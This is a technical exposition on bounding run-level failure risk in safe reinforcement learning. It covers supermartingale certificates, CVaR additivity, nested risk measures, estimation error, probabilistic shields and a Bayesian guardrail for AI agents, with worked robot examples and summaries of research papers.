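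A neural network that meets the conditions at every state in its training data may violate them at other states, so training alone does not produce a guarantee. Žikelić and colleagues build on methods that alternate between a learner, which proposes a policy and a certificate, and a verifier, which tries to prove the conditions for every state. They assume that the system's equations are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state or action can cause only a proportionally small change in the next state. Checking that the conditions hold with enough margin at the points of a fine grid can then establish them for the states in between. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, it has a million points in three dimensions and a trillion in six. Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks.

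They contrast their approach with shields that, at each step, find an action that is safe only with high probability. The errors of such a shield add up from state to state, which makes it unsuitable for long runs. Methods that approximate the system by a finite model have a similar problem, since each step adds to the approximation error and longer runs need larger models. A verified certificate avoids both problems, because its conditions are the same for a run of any length.

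### Reading certificates off value functions

Reinforcement learning already produces functions that summarise the future. A value function gives the expected total of future rewards from each state, usually with discounting. If the only reward is a penalty of 1 for failure and there is no discounting, the expected penalty is exactly the failure probability, which is a certificate. With a discount factor γ, the expected penalty D instead satisfies

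E[D(s′)] = D(s)/γ,

so it rises on average by a factor of 1/γ at every step and supports only the bound already derived for discounted limits, D(s₀)/γ^T.

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, make discounting useful by rewarding success instead of penalising failure. In the simplest case, the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in a target region that it must visit repeatedly. As it gets closer, the next reward is less discounted, so the value rises on average. Subtracting the value from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), gives a function that is never negative and falls on average until the agent arrives. Designers could then obtain a certificate from ordinary training and check it afterwards, instead of searching for one separately.

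Abate and colleagues prove this for a wide class of tasks that can combine goals, repeated visits and regions to avoid. They tested it on a 20 × 20 grid where the agent slips sideways in a third of its moves. For each of eight tasks, they compared a policy that always succeeds with one that sometimes fails. The resulting functions passed the certificate check for all eight successful policies and none of the others. A separate model checker confirmed the results.

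However, the theorems cover only policies that succeed with probability 1, so they do not certify that a policy has a 1% risk. They rule out failure by requiring a set of states that the agent never leaves. In their experiments, Abate and colleagues calculated the value functions exactly from known probabilities, and they leave value functions learned by neural networks to future work.

A certificate usually assumes that these probabilities are known, but its conditions sometimes hold even if the assumed values are somewhat wrong. For the robot beside the rack, V(x) = 0.8^x does not rise on average as long as the probability of moving towards the rack is at most 44%, so the 10.7% bound holds throughout that range. The function (2/3)^x gives a tighter bound but meets this condition only up to 40%.

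In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) construct certificates for such ranges automatically. They treat each unknown quantity as an extra part of the state that never changes, so that existing certificate methods apply to the enlarged problem. They tested their algorithms, which handle systems described by polynomials, on continuous random walks. When the algorithms produce a controller, its actions may depend on the unknown quantities, in which case the guarantee applies only if the agent finds out their true values before using it.

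### Chaining certified sub-tasks

A long task is often easier to certify in parts. Suppose the robot picks up a shelf, crosses an aisle and docks at a packing station, with a separate policy for each. Each policy i comes with a set of starting states Aᵢ and a guarantee: from every state in Aᵢ, it completes its sub-task without a failure with probability at least 1 − δᵢ. If each policy finishes inside the starting set of the next one, the probability of completing the whole chain is at least

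(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₃) ≥ 1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃).

If the sub-tasks have risks of 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3%, the chance that at least one fails is at most 1%, even if they are not independent. How the robot picked up the shelf may affect where it enters the aisle, but the second guarantee holds from every permitted entry point. Žikelić and colleagues' certificates also hold from every permitted starting state, because V is at most 1 in all of them. To chain the certificates, the target region of each one must lie within the next one's set of starting states.

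The guarantee must hold for each starting state, not just on average. Suppose engineers test the aisle policy from typical positions and measure a failure rate of 0.5%. The policy never fails from 99% of these positions, but it fails half the time from the other 1%, where the shelf sits crookedly on the robot. If the pick-up policy always leaves the shelf crooked, the aisle policy fails in half of all runs. Both policies passed their own tests, but the aisle test rarely started from the states in which the pick-up policy finishes.

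Certificates show what the handover requires. Let V₁ and V₂ be certificates for the first two sub-tasks, and suppose V₂ is at most δ₂ throughout the second policy's starting set. During the first sub-task, use the function

W = δ₂ + (1 − δ₂) × V₁.

W is at least 1 after a failure, and it does not rise on average because V₁ does not. At the handover, W is at least δ₂ and V₂ is at most δ₂, so switching to V₂ cannot raise the certificate. The whole chain therefore has a single certificate, whose starting value is the combined risk from the product formula. If the first policy can finish in a state where V₂ is 0.5, the certificate may rise at the handover and the proof fails.

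If the sets do not match, the designer can retrain one of the policies or insert another sub-task. For example, a policy that straightens the shelf might have a 0.1% risk from any position in which the pick-up policy can finish. Adding it raises the bound for the chain from 1% to 1.1%.

If several routes complete the task, a planner can choose among the certified policies. A route with two sub-tasks at 0.5% risk each has a total risk of at most about 1%, so a single longer sub-task at 0.8% is the safer choice by this bound. Since the success probabilities multiply, the planner can give each sub-task a length of −ln(1 − δᵢ), where δᵢ is its risk bound, and use any shortest-path method to find the route with the lowest total bound.

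A certificate for each sub-task stops risk from growing with the number of steps in that sub-task, but total risk still grows with the number of sub-tasks, just as it does with the number of shifts in a deployment.

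## Do per-step limits on tail risk add up?

A certificate bounds a run's expected cost or its probability of failure, but neither measures how bad the worst runs are. CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes, does, and it differed between Robots A and B even though their expected costs were equal. An engineer might therefore hope to control a whole run better by limiting each step's CVaR instead of its probability of failure.

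Suppose α is 0.1 and a run has ten independent steps, each of which fails with probability 0.01. A failure costs 1, and a step that doesn't fail costs nothing. The worst tenth of outcomes at one step consists of the 1% that cost 1 and another 9% that cost nothing, so the CVaR of the step is 0.1. About 9.6% of runs contain a failure, so the worst tenth of runs includes every failure. The expected number of failures is 0.1 per run, so the CVaR of the total cost is 0.1/0.1 = 1.0, ten times the CVaR of a single step.

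This must happen when each cost is 0 or 1. A step that fails with probability p has a CVaR of p/α as long as p is at most α, so a CVaR limit of 0.1 on each step is equivalent to limit (c) with ε = 0.01. The two limits differ only when costs vary in size.

### Why the per-step values bound the total

Consider two steps with costs X and Y, and take the tenth of runs with the highest total. The average of X over those runs can't exceed its average over the tenth of runs that are worst for X. The same holds for Y, so

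CVaR(X + Y) ≤ CVaR(X) + CVaR(Y).

CVaR is subadditive, meaning that the CVaR of a sum of costs is at most the sum of their CVaRs. So if the CVaR of each step's cost is at most w, the CVaR of the total over T steps is at most Tw. This holds even if the costs are not independent.

Value at risk (VaR), the smallest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most α, does not have this property. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011) point out in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* that VaR is not convex, so spreading costs can increase the measured risk. Suppose α is 0.1 and each of two independent steps costs 1 with probability 0.06 and 0 otherwise. The VaR of each step is 0, but the total exceeds 0 with probability 11.6%, so its VaR is 1. Limiting the failure probability at each step to ε amounts to requiring a VaR of zero at level ε, so meeting the limit at every step does not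 guarantee that the whole run meets it.

The sum of the per-step CVaRs can be far above the CVaR of the total. Over 100 independent steps with a failure probability of 0.01 each, the sum is 10, while the CVaR of the total is about 3.0. The sum is exact if all the failures fall in the same runs, so that one run in a hundred fails at every step.

### Limits that depend on the history

The CVaR values so far are taken over everything that might have happened before the step. A controller that checks its actions during a run instead uses the CVaR given what has already happened. A limit on the failure probability that holds after every history also holds over all histories together, but a limit on CVaR may not.

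Suppose a lift takes the robot to the left or right aisle with equal probability. In the left aisle, it always does damage of κ. In the right aisle, it has a 1% chance of an accident that costs 10κ and otherwise does no damage. The CVaR in the left aisle is κ. In the right aisle it is 0.01 × 10κ / 0.1, which is also κ. But seen from the start of the run, 0.5% of runs cost 10κ and 50% cost κ. The worst tenth consists of all the accidents plus 9.5% of runs from the left aisle, so its average is

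(0.005 × 10κ + 0.095 × κ) / 0.1 = 1.45κ.

The robot meets a limit of κ in each aisle but exceeds it over the whole run. The worst tenth of all runs contains 1% of the runs through the right aisle and 19% of those through the left.

When costs can't be negative, the discrepancy is bounded. Suppose the CVaR of a step is at most κ after every history, and let a be the share of runs following a given history that belong to the overall worst tenth. Those runs contribute at most 0.1κ to the average cost after that history if a is below 0.1, and at most aκ otherwise. Either way, they contribute at most (0.1 + 0.9a)κ. The average of a over all histories is 0.1, so the total contribution is at most 0.19κ. Dividing by 0.1 gives a CVaR of at most 1.9κ. For the worst fraction α instead of the worst tenth, the factor is 2 − α.

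Together with subadditivity, this implies that if the CVaR of each step's cost is at most κ after every history, the CVaR of the whole run's cost is at most (2 − α)Tκ. The conditional limits therefore bound the total risk, but the bound is almost twice their sum.

### Nested risk and time consistency

A designer can also change how to measure the risk of a run, and work backwards through it as a planner does:

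ρ₁(Z₁ + ρ₂(Z₂ + … + ρ_T(Z_T))).

Here Zₜ is the cost of step t and ρₜ is the CVaR given the history before that step. Conditional limits add up exactly under this nested risk measure. The last step contributes at most κ. Adding a fixed amount to a cost raises its CVaR by that amount, so the last two steps contribute at most 2κ, and the whole run at most Tκ.

But the nested value can be lower or higher than the whole-run CVaR, which is the average over the worst tenth of runs, so neither measure bounds the other. For the robot in the lift, the nested value is κ and the whole-run CVaR is 1.45κ. Now suppose the robot enters a crowded aisle with probability 0.1 and, once there, has an accident of cost 1 with probability 0.1. The CVaR inside the aisle is 1, and because the robot enters it in a tenth of runs, the nested value is also 1. Only 1% of runs contain an accident, so the whole-run CVaR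 is 0.1. If the accident required six successive events, each with probability 0.1, the nested value would still be 1, but the accident's probability would be one in a million and the whole-run CVaR would be 0.00001.

Managers told Iancu and colleagues that nested measurements could be "overly conservative" because they compound risks over time. Nesting is attractive because it is time consistent, meaning that it never ranks one cost below another today when it is certain to rank it above the other tomorrow. Whole-run CVaR is not time consistent. For example, the robot's owner might be offered a fixed charge of 1.2κ in place of the damage. Before the lift moves, the CVaR of the damage is 1.45κ, so the owner prefers the charge. Once the lift has arrived, the CVaR is κ whichever aisle it is in, and the owner would rather not have paid. A plan that was best at the start may therefore no longer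 look best halfway through.

Any time-consistent measure has a nested form. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) credits a proof of this to Andrzej Ruszczyński, who developed the theory for Markov decision processes in 2010. *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula* (2017) derives a more general nested formula from time consistency and attributes Ruszczyński's specific form to his extra assumptions. The nested form makes planning by backward calculation possible again. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) explains that Ruszczyński showed dynamic programming can find an optimal policy for such a measure over a finite horizon.

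However, time consistency does not determine which one-step measures to nest. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts with a policy that no other policy beats uniformly and constructs one-step measures under which that policy is time consistent. A designer therefore needs another reason to trust the one-step measures, such as a known relation between them and the risk over the whole run.

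### Bounds between the two measures

Iancu and colleagues work out which combinations of one-step measures are safe substitutes for a whole-run measure. The robot in the lift, with its whole-run CVaR of 1.45κ, illustrates each result:

| Within each aisle | Across the two aisles | Value | Relation to whole-run CVaR in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| average | CVaR | κ | never above |
| CVaR | average | κ | never above |
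| CVaR | CVaR | κ | above or below |
| CVaR | worst case | κ | above or below |
| worst case | CVaR | 10κ | never below |

The fourth row shows the controller's check, which requires an acceptable CVaR after every history. Even the largest CVaR across those histories is not an upper bound on cumulative risk. To get one, the designer has to assume the worst case in the last stage, where the rare accident happens.

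They also identify the tightest upper bound that is time consistent and coherent, meaning that it satisfies a standard set of axioms, including subadditivity. A coherent measure is the highest expected cost over a set of probability models. In their example, a cost of 100 arises if two successive moves go in different directions. The probability of moving up is the same for both moves, either 0.4 or 0.6. In either case, the moves differ with probability 0.48, so the risk at the start is 48. After the first move, whichever way it went, the worse model gives a 60% chance that the second goes the other way, so the risk is 60. The tightest bound lets the worst model change between moves, so it equals 60 at the start.

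This bound can be loose for CVaR. For the robot in the lift, it treats the accident in the right aisle as certain and gives 10κ. A designer who requires both time consistency and a safe bound would overstate this risk almost sevenfold. Iancu and colleagues prove that computing the best scaling factor between a whole-run measure and a nested one is generally NP-hard, so no efficient method is known, although they find easier special cases.

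### A decomposition that fails for choosing policies

Whole-run CVaR can be split into parts if the fraction α may differ between branches. In the lift example, the worst 1% of right-aisle runs make up 5% of the overall worst tenth, and each has a cost of 10κ. The other 95% are left-aisle runs, each with a cost of κ. The weighted average is 0.05 × 10κ + 0.95 × κ = 1.45κ, which is the correct value. For any fixed policy, the CVaR is the highest weighted average that any such division of the worst tenth can produce.

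In 2015, Yinlam Chow and three co-authors turned this into a planning method that many later papers adopted. The method adds the agent's current risk fraction to its state and computes the best action for every combination of the two. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method can give the wrong answer however finely it divides the range of fractions.

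Their counterexample defines CVaR as the average reward over the worst half of outcomes, so higher is better. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the second state, it always receives 10. In the first, it can take a safe action worth 0 or gamble, losing 50 with probability 0.4 and winning 100 with probability 0.6. If it gambles, it loses 50 in 20% of all runs. The worst half of outcomes is made up of those runs and another 30% of runs in which it receives 10, so the CVaR is −14. If it plays safe, the CVaR is 0, which is the highest any policy can achieve.

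Let z be the share of the worst half that comes from the first state. For a given z, the safe action is worth 10 − 10z, while the gamble is worth the larger of 10 − 60z and 90z − 50. To evaluate a policy, the calculation finds the z with the lowest value. That gives 0 for the safe action, at z = 1, and −14 for the gamble, at z = 0.4. Both are correct. To choose a policy, however, the method first picks the better action for each z and then looks for the lowest value:

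| z | Safe action | Gamble | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The lowest value in the last column is 4, which no policy achieves. The calculation switches from the safe action to the gamble as z passes 0.6, but the agent does not observe z, which exists only in the calculation. If a designer required a CVaR of at least 2, the method would wrongly indicate that this was possible.

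Hau and colleagues list several published claims of optimality that this refutes, and note that the error also affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to a "CVaR evaluation gap", the difference between a policy's calculated value and its true CVaR over the run.

Methods that record the accumulated cost or reward are unaffected. For costs, they rest on the formula

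CVaR_α(C) = min over m of { m + E[max(0, C − m)] / α }.

For a fixed threshold m, the agent only has to minimise the expected excess of the total over m. Dynamic programming can do this if the state includes the cost so far, as with a hard budget. The designer then searches for the best m. In the lift example, m = κ gives κ + 0.005 × 9κ / 0.1 = 1.45κ. Tracking the cost so far makes the problem larger, which is why many researchers have considered the approach inefficient.

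### The entropic risk measure

One measure of tail risk is the same whether a designer applies it to the whole run or nests it step by step. The entropic risk of a cost C is

R(C) = (1/β) · log E[e^(βC)],

where β > 0 sets the aversion to risk. For small β it is close to the average cost, and as β grows it approaches the worst case. The exponential gives large costs a disproportionate weight.

Let R(h) be the entropic risk of the total cost C given a history h. By definition, e^(βR(h)) is the average of e^(βC) over the runs that follow h. Averaging this over all histories gives E[e^(βC)], so the entropic risk of R(h) equals the entropic risk of C. The nested and whole-run values therefore agree, and conditional limits add up as they do for any nested measure. If each step's entropic risk is at most κ after every history, the entropic risk of a T-step run is at most Tκ, without the factor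 of 2 − α.

The drawback is that the measure no longer scales with the size of the cost. With β = 1, κ = €100 and costs in units of €100, the certain damage in the left aisle has a risk of 1, and the 1% chance of €1,000 in the right aisle has a risk of 5.4. In units of €1,000, the risks are 0.1 and 0.017, so the ranking reverses. The designer therefore has to choose β together with the unit of cost, and can no longer explain the result as "the average of the worst tenth".

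Entropic risk is also not subadditive. With β = 1, a step that incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.01 has an entropic risk of 0.017. Ten independent steps have a total risk of 0.17, the sum of their individual risks. If all ten always incur the cost together, the total risk is 5.4, more than thirty times that sum. Limits that average over the history therefore add up for CVaR but not for entropic risk.

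Discounting also lowers the risk measure's effective aversion. At aversion β, the entropic risk of a cost multiplied by γ equals γ times the entropic risk of the original cost at aversion βγ. For a failure 300 steps away and γ = 0.99, the effective aversion is about 5% of β, and the cost itself also has a lower weight.

Entropic risk gives only a loose bound on run-level risk. By Markov's inequality applied to e^(βC), the total reaches k with probability at most e^(β(R(C) − k)). For the ten independent steps and k = 1, the best choice of β gives a bound of 24%, compared with 10% from Boole's inequality and a true value of 9.6%. Entropic value at risk, a related measure, uses a separately chosen β for each cost, so it scales properly again, but it no longer decomposes as simply. Hau and colleagues show that one published decomposition of it is wrong even for a fixed policy. Their corrected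 version can evaluate policies but is not reliable for choosing them.

### A constrained method with a tail-risk limit

Some recent methods apply CVaR to individual steps while training the policy on whole runs. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the threshold formula for CVaR by allowing other functions in place of the excess over m. Its limit applies to the cost at a randomly drawn step, with earlier steps more likely to be drawn under discounting. If the cost is speed and α is 0.1, the limit applies to the average speed over the fastest tenth of all steps pooled across runs.

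Training works much as it does with a Lagrange multiplier on expected cost, but the penalty applies to the amount by which each step's cost exceeds m, multiplied by 1/α. The method adjusts the threshold m along with the multiplier. Lee and colleagues prove that the Lagrangian formulation is exact under a technical condition, and that the method approaches a stationary point, which may not be the best policy. Each adjustment requires a nearly optimal policy, so training is slower than with an expected-cost limit.

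They tested the method in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated control tasks, with small random disturbances added to the agent's actions. On four navigation tasks, they compared it with the same learning algorithm without any constraint:

| Task | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, with limit | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
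| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The costs are averages over the last ten evaluation episodes. An agent that violates the constraint in one episode out of ten would have a 35% chance of ten clean episodes in a row, so the zeros are weak evidence about run-level risk. They are also weak evidence about whether CVaR is useful, because the cost in these tasks is 0 or 1, and for such costs a CVaR limit below 1 on a random step is equivalent to an ordinary limit on expected discounted cost. In Button, the agent gave up almost nine-tenths of its reward.

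The speed tasks are a better test because their cost is graded. In these tasks, the threshold settled at the speed that the trained agent exceeded in a fraction α of steps, as the theory predicts. The reward also became steadier as training progressed.

But pooling the steps removes information about how harm is distributed across runs. Suppose two robots work shifts of 1,000 steps. Robot A has ten close passes in every shift, while Robot B has 1,000 in one shift out of every hundred and none in the rest. Close passes make up 1% of steps for both robots, so the CVaR at a random step, which averages over the worst tenth of steps, is 0.1 for each. Over whole shifts, the worst tenth averages 10 close passes for A and 100 for B.

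## Does the bound survive estimation error and a long deployment?

Most of the guarantees so far require exact transition probabilities. In practice, engineers estimate them from data, and small errors can add up over a run just as small risks do.

### How model error grows

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose that for every state and action, the estimated distribution of the next state is within η of the true one. A mathematician can then run the real robot and the model side by side, using shared random draws, so that they part ways with probability at most η at each step. They stay together for T steps with probability at least (1 − η)^T, so

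|true run-level risk − calculated risk| ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^T ≤ Tη.

With a per-step error of η = 0.001 over T = 1,000 steps, the bound Tη is 100%, which rules nothing out. The sharper bound is 63 percentage points. The error can be that large if the model predicts no collisions but the real robot has a hazard of 0.001 at every step, since the true risk is then 63%. Keeping the error within one percentage point over 1,000 steps requires an η of at most about 0.00001.

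By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate of a probability from n observations is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With this bound, guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.00001 at 95% confidence requires about 18 billion observations of one action in one state.

*Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) derives the data requirement for a CMDP with unknown transitions. With n samples of every state-action pair, S states and H steps, its bound on the error in any policy's expected total cost is √(32SH³/n). A run twice as long therefore needs eight times as much data for the same error. For 100 states, five actions, one constraint, 1,000 steps and an error of 0.01, the theorem requires about 5 × 10¹⁸ samples of each pair at 95% confidence. That figure is too pessimistic for collisions, because the theorem allows for a cost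 of 1 at every step and a collision can happen only once.

Their algorithm also tolerates some violation. Among all the models that fit the data, it picks the one that allows the highest reward within the cost limit. This makes a solution likely to exist, but the algorithm then checks the limit under favourable assumptions. The true cost may exceed the limit by the permitted error.

### Errors measured on another policy's states

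An error rate can also be accurate for the states where it was measured but not for the states the agent later reaches. In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert's choices. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, note that the learned policy influences which states the agent will face, so its training data may not resemble them. They show that errors then compound, with a regret bound that grows with the square of the run length.

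To see why, suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it is in states the expert visits. Its first mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it may get every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step t can therefore lead to T − t + 1 mistakes in total, and the expected number per run is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is of order T²ε. With ε = 0.00001 and T = 1,000, this is five mistakes per run, compared with 0.01 if the error rate had stayed the same everywhere. The probability of at least one mistake is still at most Tε, or 1%, because the learner remains in the expert's states until its first mistake. The quadratic growth therefore affects the total harm in a run more than the chance that a run contains any.

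A safety check tested on logged data gives a weaker guarantee, because a new policy can leave the logged states even if the check makes no mistakes. Suppose the check wrongly passes a dangerous action on a fraction ε = 0.00001 of logged steps, and the new policy departs from the logged one with probability κ at each decision. Over a run of T decisions, the two policies make the same decisions throughout with probability at least 1 − Tκ, so the risk of a wrong pass during the run is at most Tε + Tκ. With T = 1,000 and κ = 0.0001, the bound rises from 1% to 11%. A policy trained to be faster will usually differ far more often than that, and the logged error rate then gives no useful bound on the risk.

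### The risk allowed and the chance of being wrong

Estimation adds a second probability, δ, which is the chance that the data were misleading and the guarantee is false. It is easy to confuse with the permitted risk Δ. "A risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence" means Δ = 1% and δ = 5%.

Over many independent shifts, the share of failures settles near the true risk, which is at most Δ if the guarantee holds. But δ applies to a single draw of data. If that draw was misleading, the error affects every robot that relies on it, on every shift, and running more shifts does not average it out. For someone present at one shift, the two probabilities add up to a risk of at most 6%. Reducing Δ to one in a million would lower that bound only to about 5%.

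### Shields built from intervals

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set the two probabilities separately. They start from a fixed dataset and assume they know which transitions are possible, but not how likely each one is. They put a Hoeffding interval around every transition probability and divide δ equally among the intervals. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one interval fails to contain the true probability is then at most δ.

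A model checker calculates each action's risk under the worst probabilities the intervals allow, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits the action if this risk is below a threshold θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted action therefore has a true risk of at most θ. The theorem assumes that every state has an action whose calculated risk is below θ. In practice, if a state has none, the shield allows the actions whose risk is closest to θ.

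The intervals can be wide. With 1,000 possible transitions, δ = 10% and 1,000 observations of an action, each interval extends seven percentage points either way, so an outcome that never occurred in the data may still have a probability as high as 7%.

This method accounts for δ, but θ is still a threshold on each action. Galesloot and colleagues disregard past risk to keep the calculation tractable, so even with perfect data, the permitted risks can add up, as they do under a δ-shield.

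The shield was tested on four simulated tasks, with each experiment repeated 1,000 times. It improved reward most when data were scarce. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the ten worst shielded repetitions had a higher average reward than the full set of unshielded ones at every dataset size. The reward includes a penalty for unsafe states, but it does not measure the share of runs that failed.

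In some tasks, the shielded version of the original policy got worse as the dataset grew. The additional data narrowed the intervals, which lowered the worst-case risk estimates, so more actions passed the fixed threshold θ. With small datasets, some of the protection had come from wide intervals rather than from θ.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) combines uncertain probabilities with a risk allowance that the agent carries through the run. As in the earlier probabilistic shield, the agent assigns an allowance to every possible next state, but here the average of these allowances must stay within the present one under every set of probabilities that fits the data. If the true probabilities are among them, the allowance does not rise on average, so run-level risk stays within Δ for a run of any length. This bound holds with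 confidence 1 − δ.

In the lift example, the total allowance is 10%, and the crowded aisle needs at least 19%. If the data put the probability of the crowded aisle between 48% and 52%, the shield has to plan for 52%, which leaves 0.25% for the empty aisle, compared with 1% when the probability is exactly 50%. If the interval reached 53%, the crowded aisle alone would exceed the total allowance, and the shield would reject the lift. Estimating the probability to within two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 4,600 observed rides.

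Model error still adds up over a run, but now it restricts the agent instead of invalidating the bound. Suppose a robot never collides, but the data can't rule out a hazard of 0.00001 at each of 1,000 steps. Its worst-case risk is then 1%, which uses up a 1% budget before the robot takes any avoidable risk. If the data can't rule out twice that hazard, no policy can stay within the budget.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows exactly those policies that meet the limit under every set of probabilities in the uncertain model. In their experiments, agents could exceed the limit when the shield relied on single best estimates of those probabilities. Agents with robust shields stayed within it, and their reward increased with the number of samples.

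### Shields that learn during training

Interval-based shields need data before training starts, and collecting that data may be dangerous. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent collect it while a shield is already in place. By default, the method updates its estimates and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the safest continuation has at least a 95% probability of avoiding failure over the next 100 steps. If no action meets that threshold, the shield allows those whose probability is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

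Only one of the three estimators that Brorholt and colleagues compare, the one with Hoeffding intervals, has a guarantee for a finite amount of data, and it isn't the default. All three converge to the true probabilities if the agent visits every transition often enough, but a cautious shield can prevent those visits, so the agent ignores the shield on 5% of training steps and picks an action at random. The shield also doesn't account for past risk, so it would not bound run-level risk even with a perfect model.

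For each setting, they trained 100 agents and calculated how often the final policies failed. With the default settings, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe in a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, above the 5% threshold. Usually no action in that task passed the check, so the shield chose the actions that looked safest. These kept the agent on a route it already knew, because wider intervals made less explored states look riskier. In the other four tasks, between zero and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe.

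How far the shield looked ahead had a large effect in two tasks. In "crossroads", the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a dangerous but more rewarding one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", the agent collects rewards close to a gravity well.

| Steps of lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
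|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In the crossroads task, a shield with a 75-step lookahead was no better than no shield. The danger probably comes late on the road, since a 40.1% risk spread evenly over 100 steps would exceed 5% after about ten steps. In the gravity task, 99.2% of episodes were unsafe without a shield, so even a short lookahead helped.

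### Confidence at one time and at all times

Each time an adaptive shield updates its intervals, the new intervals may miss the true values. Brorholt and colleagues use δ = 10% for their Hoeffding intervals. If that figure applies to each update separately, the chance that at least one of ten updates is wrong could be as high as 100% under Boole's inequality. In an endless deployment, a fixed-confidence interval that engineers recalculate after every observation is certain to miss the true value at some point. Engineers who keep checking the data and acting on it therefore need more than a bound that is valid at one time chosen in advance.

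*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) solves this by dividing δ over time. The intervals at step t fail with probability at most 6δ/(π²t²), and these probabilities sum to at most δ. RECREG uses the same schedule to divide a risk budget, which leaves almost nothing for late steps. Dividing δ has a much milder effect, because an interval's width grows only with the square root of log(1/δ). At step one million, with δ = 5%, the interval is about three times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval from the same data.

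With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm executes meets the cost limit, even during learning. This guarantee requires known transition probabilities and a safe baseline policy. But the limit applies to the long-run average cost per step, so it doesn't bound the total harm. A limit of 0.00001, for example, allows one failure in every 100,000 steps for as long as the system runs.

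### A guardrail that considers several theories

The same gap appears in a proposal for powerful AI systems in general. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory is weighted by its initial plausibility and how well it has predicted the data. The guardrail rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory puts the action's probability of harm above a threshold C.

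The guardrail ranks theories by weight and counts a theory as plausible enough to keep if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious.

The proof that the true theory stays in the set uses Ville's inequality, as do the certificates for run-level risk. The reciprocal of the true theory's weight is a supermartingale, so the probability that the weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times the starting weight, the guardrail keeps the true theory in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is never below the true probability. For example, if the true theory starts with a weight of 1/1,000 and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.00005. The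 proof doesn't require independent data, but the true theory must start with a positive weight.

This bound holds for all actions at once, but it limits the harm from each of them separately. Bengio and colleagues calculate in a footnote that if every action had a 10% chance of harm, the chance over 25 steps would be about 93%. They do not propose a limit for the whole sequence, but the product formula supplies one:

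run-level risk ≤ 1 − (1 − C)^T + δ.

With C = 0.0001, T = 1,000 and δ = 5%, this bound is 14.5%. A designer could also define harm as occurring at any later point, but the guardrail would then need an assumption about the agent's later actions, as limit (d) does.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game of up to 25 rounds. In each round, the agent chooses one of ten options with unknown average rewards, and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. For comparison, they included a guardrail that uses the true theory and so makes no estimation error. Over 10,000 games, this guardrail prevented nearly all explosions when C, the limit on risk per action, was small enough, but with C = 0.1 the agent often caused an explosion. Estimation error can't explain those explosions. They happened because the guardrail allowed a risk of up to 10% on each action,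 and these risks accumulated over the game.

Choosing α was difficult. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, but when α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%.

### Testing steps or testing whole runs

Engineers can also test the finished robot without a model. If its true risk of failure per shift were 1% or more, the probability of 299 independent shifts without a failure would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. So after 299 such shifts, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the risk per shift is below 1%. The confidence level means that a robot with a risk of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of passing the test, not that a robot that has passed has a 95% chance of being safe.

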